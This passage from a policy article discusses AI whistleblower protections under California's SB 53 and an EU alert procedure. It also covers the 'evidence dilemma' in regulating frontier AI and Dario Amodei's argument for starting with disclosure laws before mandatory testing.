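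No alert is publicly known to have followed, though one could exist because the panel sends alerts through a secure channel. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel to agree, which makes an alert more credible but slower to issue. The Commission can now investigate without an alert, as it reportedly plans to do with OpenAI and Anthropic.

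### "A specific and substantial danger"

California sets a similar test for company employees. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain staff for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that a catastrophic risk poses "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to be right.

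The Institute for Law & AI welcomes the protection because California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of illegal conduct, and many new AI dangers break no law. But it worries that the wording will discourage employees from reporting dangers. They would have to judge whether a danger could harm more than 50 people in a single incident, which is hard to estimate for a new technology. A model that might kill hundreds of people one at a time could fall outside the definition. New York's comparable law protects someone who reports a serious danger even if it threatens only one person.

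SB 53 also protects such reports only when they come from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. It is unclear how many people that includes, and contractors, who do much of the safety testing, are probably excluded. Coxon worked on model training and posted his warning on X, so he probably would not have been protected even if he had described a specific danger.

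Reporting a broken rule is easier than forecasting a disaster. Any employee with reasonable cause can tell the authorities that a company has made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, ignored its own framework or failed to report an incident, and can show this with documents. A disclosure law can therefore turn a vague worry about a company into a claim that an official can check.

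Outsiders can learn little so far about how employees use these protections, because California exempts employees' reports from its public records law. The state is due to begin publishing yearly summaries in 2027.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early signs of danger may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or useless, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them no time to respond.

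Amodei makes the better case for waiting in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary safety rules, which are much easier to correct than a law. The company therefore supported laws that required disclosure, including SB 53. Now that it is clear what models like Mythos can do, he wants the law to require outside testing for four dangers and to let the government block models that fail.

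Amodei runs a company that such laws would regulate, and he has not always favoured this order of events. In July 2023 he recommended that the Senate require tests and audits before release, though he also told senators that the science of testing was immature. He also admits that waiting has a drawback, since he thinks policymakers' recent steps are at least a year behind the technology.

Casper and colleagues, whose 2025 paper argues that regulation should begin by uncovering evidence, also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. This does not show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling, and Newsom went on to sign several AI laws. But it is a good reason to ask what evidence would be enough and who could produce it. If only the companies can produce it, demanding proof without requiring disclosure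 in effect lets them decide when regulation begins.

A disclosure or testing law avoids much of the dilemma. It is far less burdensome than a ban, so a lower probability of harm justifies it, and it produces the evidence that a stricter law would need. Legislators can pass one without knowing which catastrophe is most likely. A general warning and a short list of ways the harm might come about were enough for SB 53.

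The information still has to lead to action. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. A developer could truthfully report an alarming risk and continue as before. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), which gives California a regular chance to address this.
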